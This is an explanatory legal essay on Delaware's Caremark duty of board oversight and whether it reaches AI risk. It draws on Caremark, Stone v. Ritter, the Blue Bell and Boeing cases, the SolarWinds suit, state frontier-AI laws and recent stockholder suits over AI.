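# Caremark oversight duties and director liability for AI risk

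## The board's duty of oversight and the argument for applying it to AI

The directors of a Delaware corporation owe it a duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to maintain a system that reports the company's central risks to them and to monitor what it reports. A lawsuit alleging breach of this duty is called a Caremark claim, after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. Some lawyers and scholars argue that the duty extends to artificial intelligence, so that the board of a company that builds or depends on AI must monitor its dangers, and directors who make no attempt to do so may be personally liable for the company's losses. Delaware's rule matters far beyond the state because roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to Patrick Meson, counsel at a New York investment bank.

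*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI oversight as of May 2026. Lawyers at the firm Akerman still knew of no final decision when they wrote *Operational AI Washing* for Law360 in June. The Court of Chancery has dealt with AI in a fraud case, but that case concerned false claims about a product, not a board's supervision (Bloomberg Law, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026). The oversight theory has also reached a federal court in California, where a stockholder suit alleges that the board of Google's parent ignored signs that the company was unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, November 2026).

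### The Caremark decision

Caremark International sold infusion therapy, growth hormone treatment and other health services, partly to patients covered by the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid. Federal law forbade health care providers to pay for referrals of these patients. Caremark paid doctors through consulting agreements and research grants, and some of those doctors prescribed its products. In August 1994 a federal grand jury in Minnesota charged the company with paying one Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone. Caremark later pleaded guilty to mail fraud. Its fines, civil payments and settlement with private insurers came to about $250 million, and stockholders sued to recover that sum from the directors.

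The two sides settled before the case reached judgment. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996) only had to decide whether the settlement was fair, which required him to estimate the strength of the claims. He thought they were "extremely weak". Lawyers had advised the board that the contracts were lawful, the outside auditor had found no material weakness in the company's controls, and the company had an ethics manual and a hotline for reporting misconduct. The plaintiffs first asked the directors who were also officers to give up stock options, but dropped the request, and the final terms took no money from any director. Caremark promised a new compliance committee and more regular reports to the board, benefits that Allen called "very modest".

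In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. Allen read that precedent narrowly enough to allow a duty to monitor. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without timely information, and that the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 had since raised the penalties for corporate crime while rewarding companies that had compliance programs. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to assure themselves that an adequate information and reporting system exists. The system's level of detail remains a matter of business judgment, and Allen accepted that no system would catch every violation.

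He set a much higher bar for liability, requiring a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, for example by a board that never even tried to set up a reporting system. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. He thought this difficulty was probably good for stockholders, because capable people are more willing to join boards when liability is hard to prove. The directors in Caremark, the case that first stated the duty, would very probably have won.

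### Stone v. Ritter and the duty of loyalty

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later, in a case about AmSouth Bank. In 2000 two men running a Ponzi scheme arranged for a Tennessee branch of the bank to hold accounts for their investors. At least one employee suspected something illegal, but the bank did not file timely suspicious activity reports, which federal law requires. In 2004 AmSouth paid a $40 million fine and a $10 million civil penalty. Two stockholders, William and Sandra Stone, sued fifteen present and former directors. They conceded that no warnings had reached the board, but argued that the board had failed to set up monitoring that would have produced them.

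In *Stone v. Ritter*, Holland (2006) wrote the opinion rejecting the plaintiffs' claim. A consultant's report that the plaintiffs themselves had relied on described a compliance officer who had briefed the board every year for five years, a compliance department of nineteen people and quarterly reviews by a board committee. The Treasury's financial crimes bureau had concluded that the bank's compliance program lacked adequate board oversight, and the lower court had said that the bank's controls were plainly inadequate in hindsight. Holland found this insufficient to sustain the claim, writing that the plaintiffs were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

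Holland's opinion defined the two kinds of Caremark claim, either of which is enough alone. In a reporting-system claim, the plaintiff alleges that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up board-level reporting on a central risk. In a red-flag claim, the plaintiff alleges that the board had a reporting system but the directors consciously failed to monitor it or ignored its warnings. Both require proof that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Consciously disregarding a known duty is bad faith, while gross negligence is not enough. Holland took this concept from the court's *Disney* decision of the same year, which also treated an intent to violate positive law (binding statutes and regulations) as bad faith.

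Allen had treated monitoring as part of the duty of care. Holland moved it into the duty of loyalty, on the ground that a director cannot be loyal to a company without honestly believing that she is acting in its interest. (Two accounts of AI and the duty, the law firm Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) and the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, credit Allen with this step, but it was Holland's.)

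The move greatly affects directors' liability for damages. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute permits exculpation, which means that a company's charter may include a clause removing directors' liability in damages for breach of the duty of care. Such clauses are routine, and Caremark's directors cited theirs in seeking dismissal of the case. No clause can cover disloyalty or bad faith, however. Under such a clause, directors owe no damages for mere carelessness about a risk, even if the company lost billions, but they may owe damages if they knew that the board had to watch the risk and chose not to. The plaintiff therefore has to prove the directors' state of mind, and bad faith is the main dispute in nearly every oversight suit.

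### How a suit proceeds

An oversight suit normally follows public trouble such as a fine or an accident. The stockholder often begins with a books-and-records demand, a request under Section 220 of the corporation statute to inspect board minutes and similar documents. Since amendments in 2025, the right has centered on these formal records. The stockholder's lawyers look for years of minutes with no mention of the risk, or for a warning that drew no response. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, note that plaintiffs continue to support their claims with such records. The records may also help the defense. In response to the Stones' demand, AmSouth produced an anti-money-laundering policy that its board had adopted four months before the company learned of the criminal investigation. Holland counted the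 policy in the directors' favor.

The stockholder then files a derivative complaint, suing on the company's behalf because the company suffered the loss. The board normally decides whether a company sues, so the stockholder must either ask the board to act or establish demand futility, meaning that the board cannot be trusted with the decision. In an oversight case, the stockholder usually argues that the directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves and that they face a "substantial likelihood of liability". In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court restated the test as a set of questions about each director, one of which is still whether the director faces that likelihood of liability. Demand is excused if at least half the board fails the test.

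This procedural rule gives directors much of their protection. A stockholder has to set out particular facts suggesting bad faith at the start, before taking testimony or reading internal email. If most of the board has changed since the events, the suit may fail altogether, because the new directors face no liability and can decide for themselves whether to sue the old ones.

The directors then move to dismiss, and many suits end there. Larkin and colleagues observed after the Boeing ruling of August 2026 that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after widely publicized events. Claims that survive tend to settle. Trials are so rare that writers disagree about which was the first. Yehonatan Shiman, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, writes that the first against directors of a public company was "perhaps" the trial of an $8 billion claim by Meta's stockholders, which began on July 16, 2025, and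 ended in a settlement on the second day. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) instead identifies the first as the Blue Bell trial, which concluded in late March 2026.

### Who recovers, and who pays

Any money won in a derivative suit goes to the company to compensate it for its own losses, such as fines, settlements and lost business. The people hurt by the misconduct receive nothing from the suit. The investors who lost money in the Ponzi scheme had to bring their own actions, and they named AmSouth as a defendant. If the Stones had won, the bank would have recovered some or all of its $50 million, and the investors none of it. The plaintiffs' lawyers can earn fees even when the directors pay nothing. In *Caremark*, Allen awarded them $816,000 plus expenses.

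This limit is serious for AI. Suppose that criminals use a company's model to disable a hospital. The patients' injuries count in an oversight suit only to the extent that some other law makes the company pay for them or the company loses customers over the attack. A stockholder therefore has almost nothing to sue for when a danger would greatly harm the public but barely affect the company. The plaintiff must also show that the board's failure caused the loss. Allen pointed out that even an adequate information system would not prevent every loss, so a court would have to decide whether a better system would have prevented the loss in question.

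Two further arrangements can protect a director from paying a judgment personally: indemnification, which is the company's promise to cover a director's costs, and directors' and officers' insurance. Irvin, Tucker and colleagues explain in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* that a typical indemnity protects a director who acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the action served the company. A finding of bad faith therefore removes this protection along with exculpation. The rule for derivative suits is stricter than their account suggests. Under Section 145(b) of the corporation statute, the company may pay a director's legal expenses but not a judgment that the director owes to the company, because the company would then be paying itself.

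Insurance can cover liabilities that the company cannot. Policies typically exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but often only once a court has made a final finding or the director has admitted the conduct, and a settlement usually involves neither. Irvin and colleagues, writing after a January 2023 Delaware ruling, found no standard exclusion for claims about a company's reliance on AI, though they thought insurers might not yet have had time to consider one. A director is therefore most likely to pay personally when a court has entered judgment for bad faith and the insurer refuses to pay or the policy runs out, though few cases come close to that outcome.

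### The argument and its proponents

Set out in steps, the case for applying the duty to AI runs as follows:

1. For some companies, AI risk is central to the business.
2. The board itself must therefore try in good faith to monitor it.
3. Having no system for doing so, or ignoring the warnings of the system it has, shows bad faith.
4. Exculpation does not cover bad faith.
5. Directors may therefore have to pay for the resulting losses.

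*Stone* settles the fourth premise. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Blue Bell ice cream case, tests the first two because it made the board's duty depend on whether a risk is mission-critical, meaning so central to the company's business that the board itself must try to monitor it. The two Boeing suits test the third, since one involved a board with hardly any safety reporting and the other a board that had built a good deal of it. *McDonald's* (2023) bears on the conclusion because it extended directors' oversight duty to officers.

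Proponents differ in how many companies they think the first premise covers. Meson, writing in June 2026, makes the broadest claim, arguing that for boards "the decision to deploy or build AI is a Caremark event" and that directors' personal exposure begins before anyone switches the tool on. His examples are narrower. He thinks board-level monitoring "almost certainly" becomes a duty where, for example, AI screens for money laundering at a bank or makes credit and hiring decisions. He also overstates the point about timing, because a company that has lost nothing yet has no damages to recover, however poorly its board prepared.

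An essay from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics lists four settings in which a claim might succeed. In the first three, AI is the essence of the company's business, is central to its operations, or supports those operations in a high-risk area. The fourth is routine use that leads to foreseeable harm, which is the hardest to reconcile with *Stone* because failing to prevent foreseeable harm is ordinarily negligence. The essay concedes that a court might have to imagine an "extreme hypothetical", a phrase from a 2022 ruling on cybersecurity, to count AI as mission-critical, but it suggests that some uses of AI could plausibly fit that description.

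Other versions rely mainly on the third premise. In a commentary for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Irvin and colleagues discuss the "black box" problem, in which even the engineers who built a model may be unable to explain its decisions. They suggest that if a company lets such a model make critical decisions, a court could find that the company has utterly failed to give its board usable information. They also suggest that publicity about the danger would make a red-flag claim more likely. The first suggestion stretches *Stone*, where the test was whether the directors had tried. A board can try hard to supervise a system that nobody fully understands by asking for test results, incident reports and limits on use.

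Akin starts from the lack of regulation. Rules on audit committees and codes of ethics give directors a minimum they can point to, whereas AI law is too fragmented for them to know when they have done enough. This is a fair reason for a cautious board to do more, but a weaker reason to expect liability, because a plaintiff must show that directors knew of a duty and disregarded it, and that knowledge is harder to prove without clear rules. In *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Tian (2026) applies the doctrine to the Nvidia board's deference to its chief executive: "If they never asked him, that is the Caremark problem."

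### AI as a tool of oversight

All these writers treat AI mainly as something for the board to monitor, but companies also use AI to do the monitoring. Software screens transactions for fraud, looks for network intruders and sorts employees' complaints, so it determines which problems reach the directors. Law professor Pierluigi Matera focuses on this use of AI in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He argues that the legal standard is still bad faith, as set in *Stone*, but that the evidence directors use to show their good faith changes.

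In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera argues that directors need not understand how a model works but should know where the company relies on one, make a manager responsible for it, have its performance reviewed and give staff a way to report anomalies. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on competent experts, but Matera warns that a board may lose that protection if it delegates the whole task of oversight and never checks on it.

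Red flags are the harder case because, if the software misses a crime, the board receives no warning that it could consciously ignore. Matera proposes looking for signs that the monitoring itself is failing, which he calls second-order red flags. Suppose a bank's model reports fewer suspicious transactions every quarter while regulators send more and more inquiries. Directors who see both trends and do nothing have ignored a warning, even though the model raised no alarm. Matera miscites *Stone* as a case in which liability depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations; the plaintiffs there conceded that there were no red flags, and they lost. The decision does support his other point, that failing to detect a problem is not in itself bad faith.

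AI monitoring also produces more records, including validation reports, alert histories and the minutes of meetings at which directors discussed them. Matera expects these records to help plaintiffs in some cases and directors in others. Bongiorno and colleagues argue that when nobody can explain why a model behaved as it did, it is harder for a company to diagnose an incident and to reassure a court that the problem is under control. It is also harder for a stockholder to plead that the directors knew of the fault.

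## The Blue Bell case and whether AI safety is a mission-critical risk

The test for a mission-critical risk comes from a lawsuit over a food safety failure. In early 2015 Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had to recall all its products because of an outbreak of the bacterium listeria that killed three people. The company shut down production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it accepted a private equity investment, which diluted its existing stockholders. One of them, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and two executives on the company's behalf.

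### What the Blue Bell board lacked

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and paid outsiders to audit its plants, so the judge thought Marchand was complaining only that the company's controls had worked badly, which is not enough under *Stone*. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Chief Justice Leo Strine, who wrote the opinion, found that management was required to give the board almost no information about food safety.

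No board committee dealt with food safety. No protocol required managers to send the board safety reports, and the directors had no regular schedule for discussing the subject. Tests found listeria repeatedly in 2013 and 2014. Managers received the results, but the minutes do not show that the directors did, although the directors had heard some favorable news about safety. According to the complaint, the board first discussed listeria in February 2015, after the recalls had begun.

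The directors replied that Blue Bell was subject to food safety rules and its managers followed them. Strine called this a "mundane reality" that did not defeat the claim. Inspections and manuals showed that managers did some safety work, but the claim was about whether the board had tried to supervise it. He also held that directors could act in bad faith even if the company complied with some of the rules. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) quotes his "bottom-line requirement" that directors must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up reasonable board-level reporting. Ice cream was Blue Bell's only product, and Strine described its safety as "essential and mission critical".

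The court in *Marchand* found nobody liable, although some accounts treat the decision as a judgment against the directors. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (Lockwood, 2019) explains that the court ruled at the pleading stage, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's specific allegations are true. The directors could still show at trial that they had discussed food safety in ways the minutes did not record.

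### The trial

That trial came almost seven years later. A special board committee investigated and at first decided that the company would pursue the claims itself, which turned Blue Bell from a nominal defendant into a plaintiff. In 2024 the committee handed the case back to the estate of Marchand, who had died two years earlier. The company then argued that a $60 million settlement of another outbreak lawsuit in 2020 had released the claims. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected that argument in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025) notes that the company had kept silent about the settlement's effect for more than five years.

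Cook heard the case over five days, starting on February 24, 2026, with the last day scheduled for March 25. Andy Kollman, the quality control manager during the outbreak, gave some of the most damaging testimony. He had begun testing finished products after the US Army, an important customer, complained about bacteria in its samples. In 2011 the tests found possible listeria. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026), Kollman testified that the then chief executive stopped further tests and sent the products out for sale.

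This testimony is bad for the chief executive, Paul Kruse, who had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid a fine. The other directors can say that a manager kept the danger from them, but the estate can answer that a rule requiring test results to go to the board would have made the danger much harder to hide. A similar dispute could arise at an AI company if its chief executive canceled a test for dangerous capabilities before a release and the board had never asked to see such tests.

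Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) reported that the defendants went to trial without directors' and officers' insurance. In many other oversight cases, insurers have paid the settlement. A bad-faith judgment against Blue Bell's directors could therefore lead to the rare outcome of directors paying with their own money.

In an analysis after the trial, Bloomberg Law called a win for the directors "highly probable", although it said their testimony about the company's reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows". It is unclear whether Cook has since ruled. The Delaware Courts' *All Courts Opinions and Orders* list, which covers only October 28 to November 2, 2026, includes no decision in the case. A written opinion would be valuable whichever side won, because judges have said a great deal about how to plead bad faith in an oversight case but very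 little about how to prove it. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), warned that the court could set the standard "at such an extreme level that it has no real bite".

### How much *Marchand* changed

Plaintiffs did well immediately after *Marchand*. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) reviewed 21 trial court opinions and found that judges refused to dismiss four of the next nine oversight cases, but it still concluded that the claims were difficult to plead. The most prominent case to survive dismissal since then was against Meta's leaders over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. The stockholders also alleged that the company had overpaid in a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to protect its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

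The July 2025 trial ended in a settlement days before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to DLA Piper (2025). Scott+Scott's *Meta Platforms, Inc. (f/k/a Facebook, Inc.)*, a case study by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, lists the terms as $190 million in cash and changes to Meta's whistleblower program, its standards for independent directors and its insider trading policies. The cash was about 2.4 percent of the $8 billion claimed. A similar case over suspicious opioid shipments by the drug distributor Cencora settled for $111 million. These are large sums for an oversight suit, but neither settlement established that a director acted in bad faith.

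Yehonatan Shiman has studied every Delaware oversight decision since 1996. In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) concludes that the supposed revolution in directors' duties is "more rhetoric than reality". Boards have changed their practices because they believe the law has become stricter, yet judges seldom impose liability. He returned to the subject in a September 2026 post, *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*. By "oversized" he means that the doctrine's reputation has outgrown its legal effect. If he is right, an AI company's lawyers may persuade its board to set up a safety committee by citing *Marchand*, even though the directors would probably win if sued for refusing.

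### Which companies resemble Blue Bell

*Marchand* gives no formula for deciding which risks are mission-critical. In *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (2026), Ryan Bubb and Gabriel Cohen treat a risk's centrality to the company as evidence of the directors' state of mind, and point out that it is not formally part of the claim. A board might overlook a minor risk innocently, but if it makes no attempt to monitor the danger most likely to ruin the company, a judge can infer that it knew its duty and ignored it.

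A company that earns nearly all its revenue from frontier AI models (the most capable ones) resembles Blue Bell most closely, because a serious failure of that one product could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and lead a regulator to restrict sales. But "AI safety" is a much looser term than "food safety". It can mean preventing false answers, stopping criminals from getting help with a biological weapon, or keeping control of a model that acts on its own. A broader definition makes it easier to call the risk mission-critical, but also easier for directors to show that they monitored some part of it. If a board heard regularly about false answers but never about weapons, the plaintiff would have to persuade the judge to treat weapons as a separate mission-critical risk. Otherwise, the reports on false answers would show that the board had a reporting system.

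The duty is clearest for a company whose product runs on AI in a dangerous setting, such as an operator of driverless taxis. Passenger safety is mission-critical whether a person or a program drives, and vehicle safety law already applies. The closest precedent is *Clovis Oncology*, decided a few months after *Marchand*. Clovis was a small drug company that depended on one promising cancer drug. The stockholders alleged that its board knew the company was inflating the drug's success rate by counting tumor responses that later scans had not confirmed, which the clinical trial's rules did not allow. When the true rate came out, the stock fell 70 percent and lost $1 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini. The Court of Chancery let the red-flag claim proceed. A maker of diagnostic software whose directors knew that it was misreporting its accuracy to regulators would be in much the same position.

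Most companies use AI for back-office work such as sorting invoices or drafting letters, where a failure would be a nuisance, so *Marchand* gives their boards little reason for concern. Bubb and Cohen quote *McDonald's*, under which directors may decide in good faith what monitoring resources, "if any", to give a peripheral risk. Meson's example of a bank that uses AI to screen for money laundering is different because money laundering law is central to banking. The board would have to supervise that work even if clerks did it by hand. When a company uses AI in this way, its board can usefully ask which legal duties the company uses the software to meet.

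### Business risk and breach of law

Even a central risk may not be enough for a claim. The main obstacle is that judges distinguish between breaking positive law and running a business badly. This distinction became firm in 2009 with *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. The bank had lost billions of dollars on securities tied to subprime mortgages, and stockholders argued that the directors had ignored years of public warnings about the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. He reasoned that banks make money by taking risks, and that a judge who punished directors for misjudging a risk would be second-guessing a business decision in hindsight. Ignoring signs of illegality is different because directors may not choose to break the law, however profitable it would be.

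Bubb and Cohen call the resulting rule the "illegality prerequisite". They think it prevents the doctrine, in practice, from reaching even the board inattention that preceded Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. They also find the rule hard to justify as stockholder protection, since stockholders can lose just as much from a lawful disaster as from an unlawful one. They would split the duty into a duty to monitor the business, for which a charter could exculpate directors, and a duty to monitor legal compliance, for which it could not. Delaware's courts have not adopted their proposal.

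The case that matters most for AI concerned the software company SolarWinds. Hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to one of its products, and as many as 18,000 customers downloaded it. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), stockholders alleged that the board had left cybersecurity to two committees, neither of which reported to the full board on the subject in the roughly two years before the attack was discovered. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for such a company but dismissed the suit. The plaintiffs had identified no positive law that the company had broken. They relied partly on cybersecurity guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which did not require any particular defenses. The committees had also exercised some oversight, however little, and Glasscock was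 unwilling to treat weak reporting as bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

A comparable AI case could involve criminals using a company's model to attack a hospital, and a board committee that had received one briefing on misuse in two years. Before 2026, a plaintiff in the United States could have cited the developer's voluntary safety policy and the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, but neither is positive law. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) reports that the Court of Chancery, in *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* (2026), explained that oversight duties focus on a company's own compliance and do not extend to detecting misconduct by outsiders. Because the criminals in this example are outsiders, the plaintiff would also need to show that the developer itself broke a rule.

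Glasscock left open the possibility that an extreme case could succeed without a breach of law. An example might be a board that knew its model could help someone kill thousands of people and refused to hear more about it. However, no Delaware plaintiff has yet won on this ground.

### Laws on frontier AI

Proponents of the AI theory can reply that AI safety is becoming positive law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company can therefore be penalized for ignoring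 a safety policy that was voluntary in 2025.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to give its safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Blue Bell's directors could say that nobody had told them about the listeria. Directors of a large developer that obeys this rule will have much more trouble making that argument. If the developer has no such process, the plaintiff can point to a missing reporting system that the law specifically requires.

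New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties, with a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

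| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers | What a stockholder might allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | Directors knew the company was breaking its own framework, or ignored the quarterly staff reports |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | The board had no way to learn of incidents or of missed deadlines |
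| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit | Directors read an auditor's finding of noncompliance and did nothing |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | For models posing systemic risk: test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | The board did not monitor testing, or ignored a warning from the Commission |

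These laws would have changed the argument in a case like *SolarWinds*, but they help a plaintiff less than it may appear from the table. The American statutes mostly regulate what a developer writes down, publishes and reports. They let each developer choose much of its own safety standard, so a company could follow a weak framework and have a disaster without breaking any law. The main duties also don't apply to smaller developers.

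Damages may also be too small to justify a suit. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Directors are not allowed to break the law and accept the fine, but few lawyers would spend years pursuing $1 million on the company's behalf. Fines under the EU AI Act could support a much larger suit, because they reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in turnover could owe $1.5 billion. A Delaware judge would probably treat a binding European rule as positive law, but no ruling has tested this for the AI Act.

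### The first stockholder suits over AI

Stockholders brought AI-related suits over Adobe in April 2026, Apple in September and Alphabet, Google's parent, in November. The Apple and Alphabet complaints rest on copyright and biometric privacy law and do not concern catastrophic risk. The Alphabet suit, which concerns the training of Google's models, is weeks old.

The plaintiffs' choice of which laws to cite follows from *Citigroup* and *SolarWinds*. Copyright and privacy statutes are binding, and breaking them is expensive. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company willfully infringes, and Illinois's biometric privacy law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Lawsuits by authors or users can also serve as the warnings required for a red-flag claim. A plaintiff worried about an AI catastrophe that has not happened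 has no loss to recover and usually no broken law to cite.

Even in these suits, plaintiffs face serious difficulty proving the directors' state of mind. Courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted material counts as fair use, which the law permits. If a company's lawyers advised that its training was lawful, the directors can make the same defense as Caremark's board, whose lawyers had approved the contracts with doctors. Apple's directors can also point out that Delaware's rule does not bind them directly, because Apple is incorporated in California. California judges often look to Delaware decisions for guidance, however.

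## The two Boeing cases and what a board must do about AI safety

Two lawsuits against Boeing's directors are the best guide to how closely a board must supervise a dangerous technology. Judge Morgan Zurn decided both cases, which concerned the 737 MAX airliner. In 2021 she let stockholders sue a board that had received hardly any reports on airplane safety. In August 2026 she dismissed a suit against a board that had received a great many safety reports. By then she was a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, sitting temporarily in the Court of Chancery.

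### The crashes and the 2021 ruling

One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The plane's large engines tended to tilt its nose up, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, to push the nose back down. The software relied on a single sensor, although ice, lightning or a bird could make it give false readings. Between 2004 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received more than 216 reports of such sensors failing. In both crashes the software forced the plane down.

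*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) took the following facts from the stockholders' complaint. In 2013, engineers proposed a way to detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. An internal analysis found that the software could cause a catastrophe if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, but Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four. In 2018, a senior engineer at the factory told his superiors he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. None of the employees' complaints reached the board.

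None of the Boeing board's five standing committees was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it never mentioned the safety of the 737 MAX from the plane's development until regulators grounded it. Boeing's internal safety review group had no way to report to the directors.

Zurn found these allegations "remarkably similar" to those in *Marchand*, the Blue Bell ice cream case, and let the reporting-system claim proceed. Boeing's lawyers pointed to slides that called safety an "enduring value" and to the board's updates on FAA certification. Zurn answered that the directors had followed certification mainly to track production and revenue, and that, as in *Marchand*, regulatory compliance was no substitute for board oversight.

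The evidence of bad faith was also unusually direct. After the second crash, director Arthur Collins urged the board to spend a whole meeting on quality. He recalled that another board he had served on began every meeting with product safety. David Calhoun, the lead director, falsely told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. Zurn inferred that the directors knew they had fallen short.

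The red-flag claim survived as well. Even without a reporting system, the directors inevitably learned of the first crash because it was in the news. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to them about it a week later and assured them that the plane was safe. Attendance at the board's first call about the crash was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay any investigation until regulators had finished theirs, and a second plane crashed two weeks later.

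The claim against Boeing's officers failed because a stockholder must show demand futility separately for each claim, and the plaintiffs had not explained why the directors could not fairly decide whether to sue the officers. Zurn therefore did not have to decide whether officers owe a duty of oversight. The Court of Chancery held in *McDonald's* in 2023 that they do.

### Who paid the settlement

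Two months after the ruling, the parties settled for $237.5 million. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' and officers' insurance, the insurers, not the directors or Boeing, paid all of it. The plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for up to 12.5 percent of the settlement, or about $29.7 million. The settlement was the largest ever in a Delaware oversight case, but it came to about 1 percent of Boeing's 2020 estimate of what the crashes had cost it.

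The governance reforms may have mattered more. Boeing agreed to have at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep the chief executive and board chair roles separate. Its chief safety officer had to report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, created in August 2019. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a case summary by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, also lists a five-year program for an ombudsperson to hear employees' safety concerns.

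### The door-plug blowout and the 2026 ruling

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had taken out four bolts to repair rivets and not put the bolts back. They kept no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work. The FAA later alleged 97 instances of noncompliance by Boeing.

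This time the plaintiffs spent 95 pages of their complaint listing reports that they said the directors had ignored. They did not claim that Boeing lacked a reporting system. Airplane safety came up at every board meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, including three times in the week after the blowout. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit on August 13, agreeing with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." The dismissal was with prejudice, which bars the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represented Boeing.

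Zurn drew on earlier decisions for her test of a red flag, which has four conditions:

1. **The directors saw the warning.** Yearly compliance reports told Boeing's board that the FAA had sent letters of investigation, but the plaintiffs did not show that the directors knew what the letters were about.
2. **It was clear enough to demand action.** The board knew that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and a 2023 report admitted that efforts to stop this had not yet produced "meaningful improvement". Zurn saw a problem that management was handling, with no sign that the board had to step in.
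3. **It resembled the later harm.** The plaintiffs did not connect warnings about debris left in planes, or about unapproved parts, to the missing bolts.
4. **It went beyond general business risk.** An inexperienced workforce makes mistakes more likely, but hiring and training are ordinary business problems.

Even then, directors are liable only if they consciously ignored the warning.

The opinion is less clear about whether the danger must involve a violation of law. Zurn quoted one precedent under which a red flag may show that the company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". Another precedent she cited refers only to obvious legal violations. A stockholder suing over an AI danger that no statute forbids would rely on the first precedent, and the directors would rely on the second.

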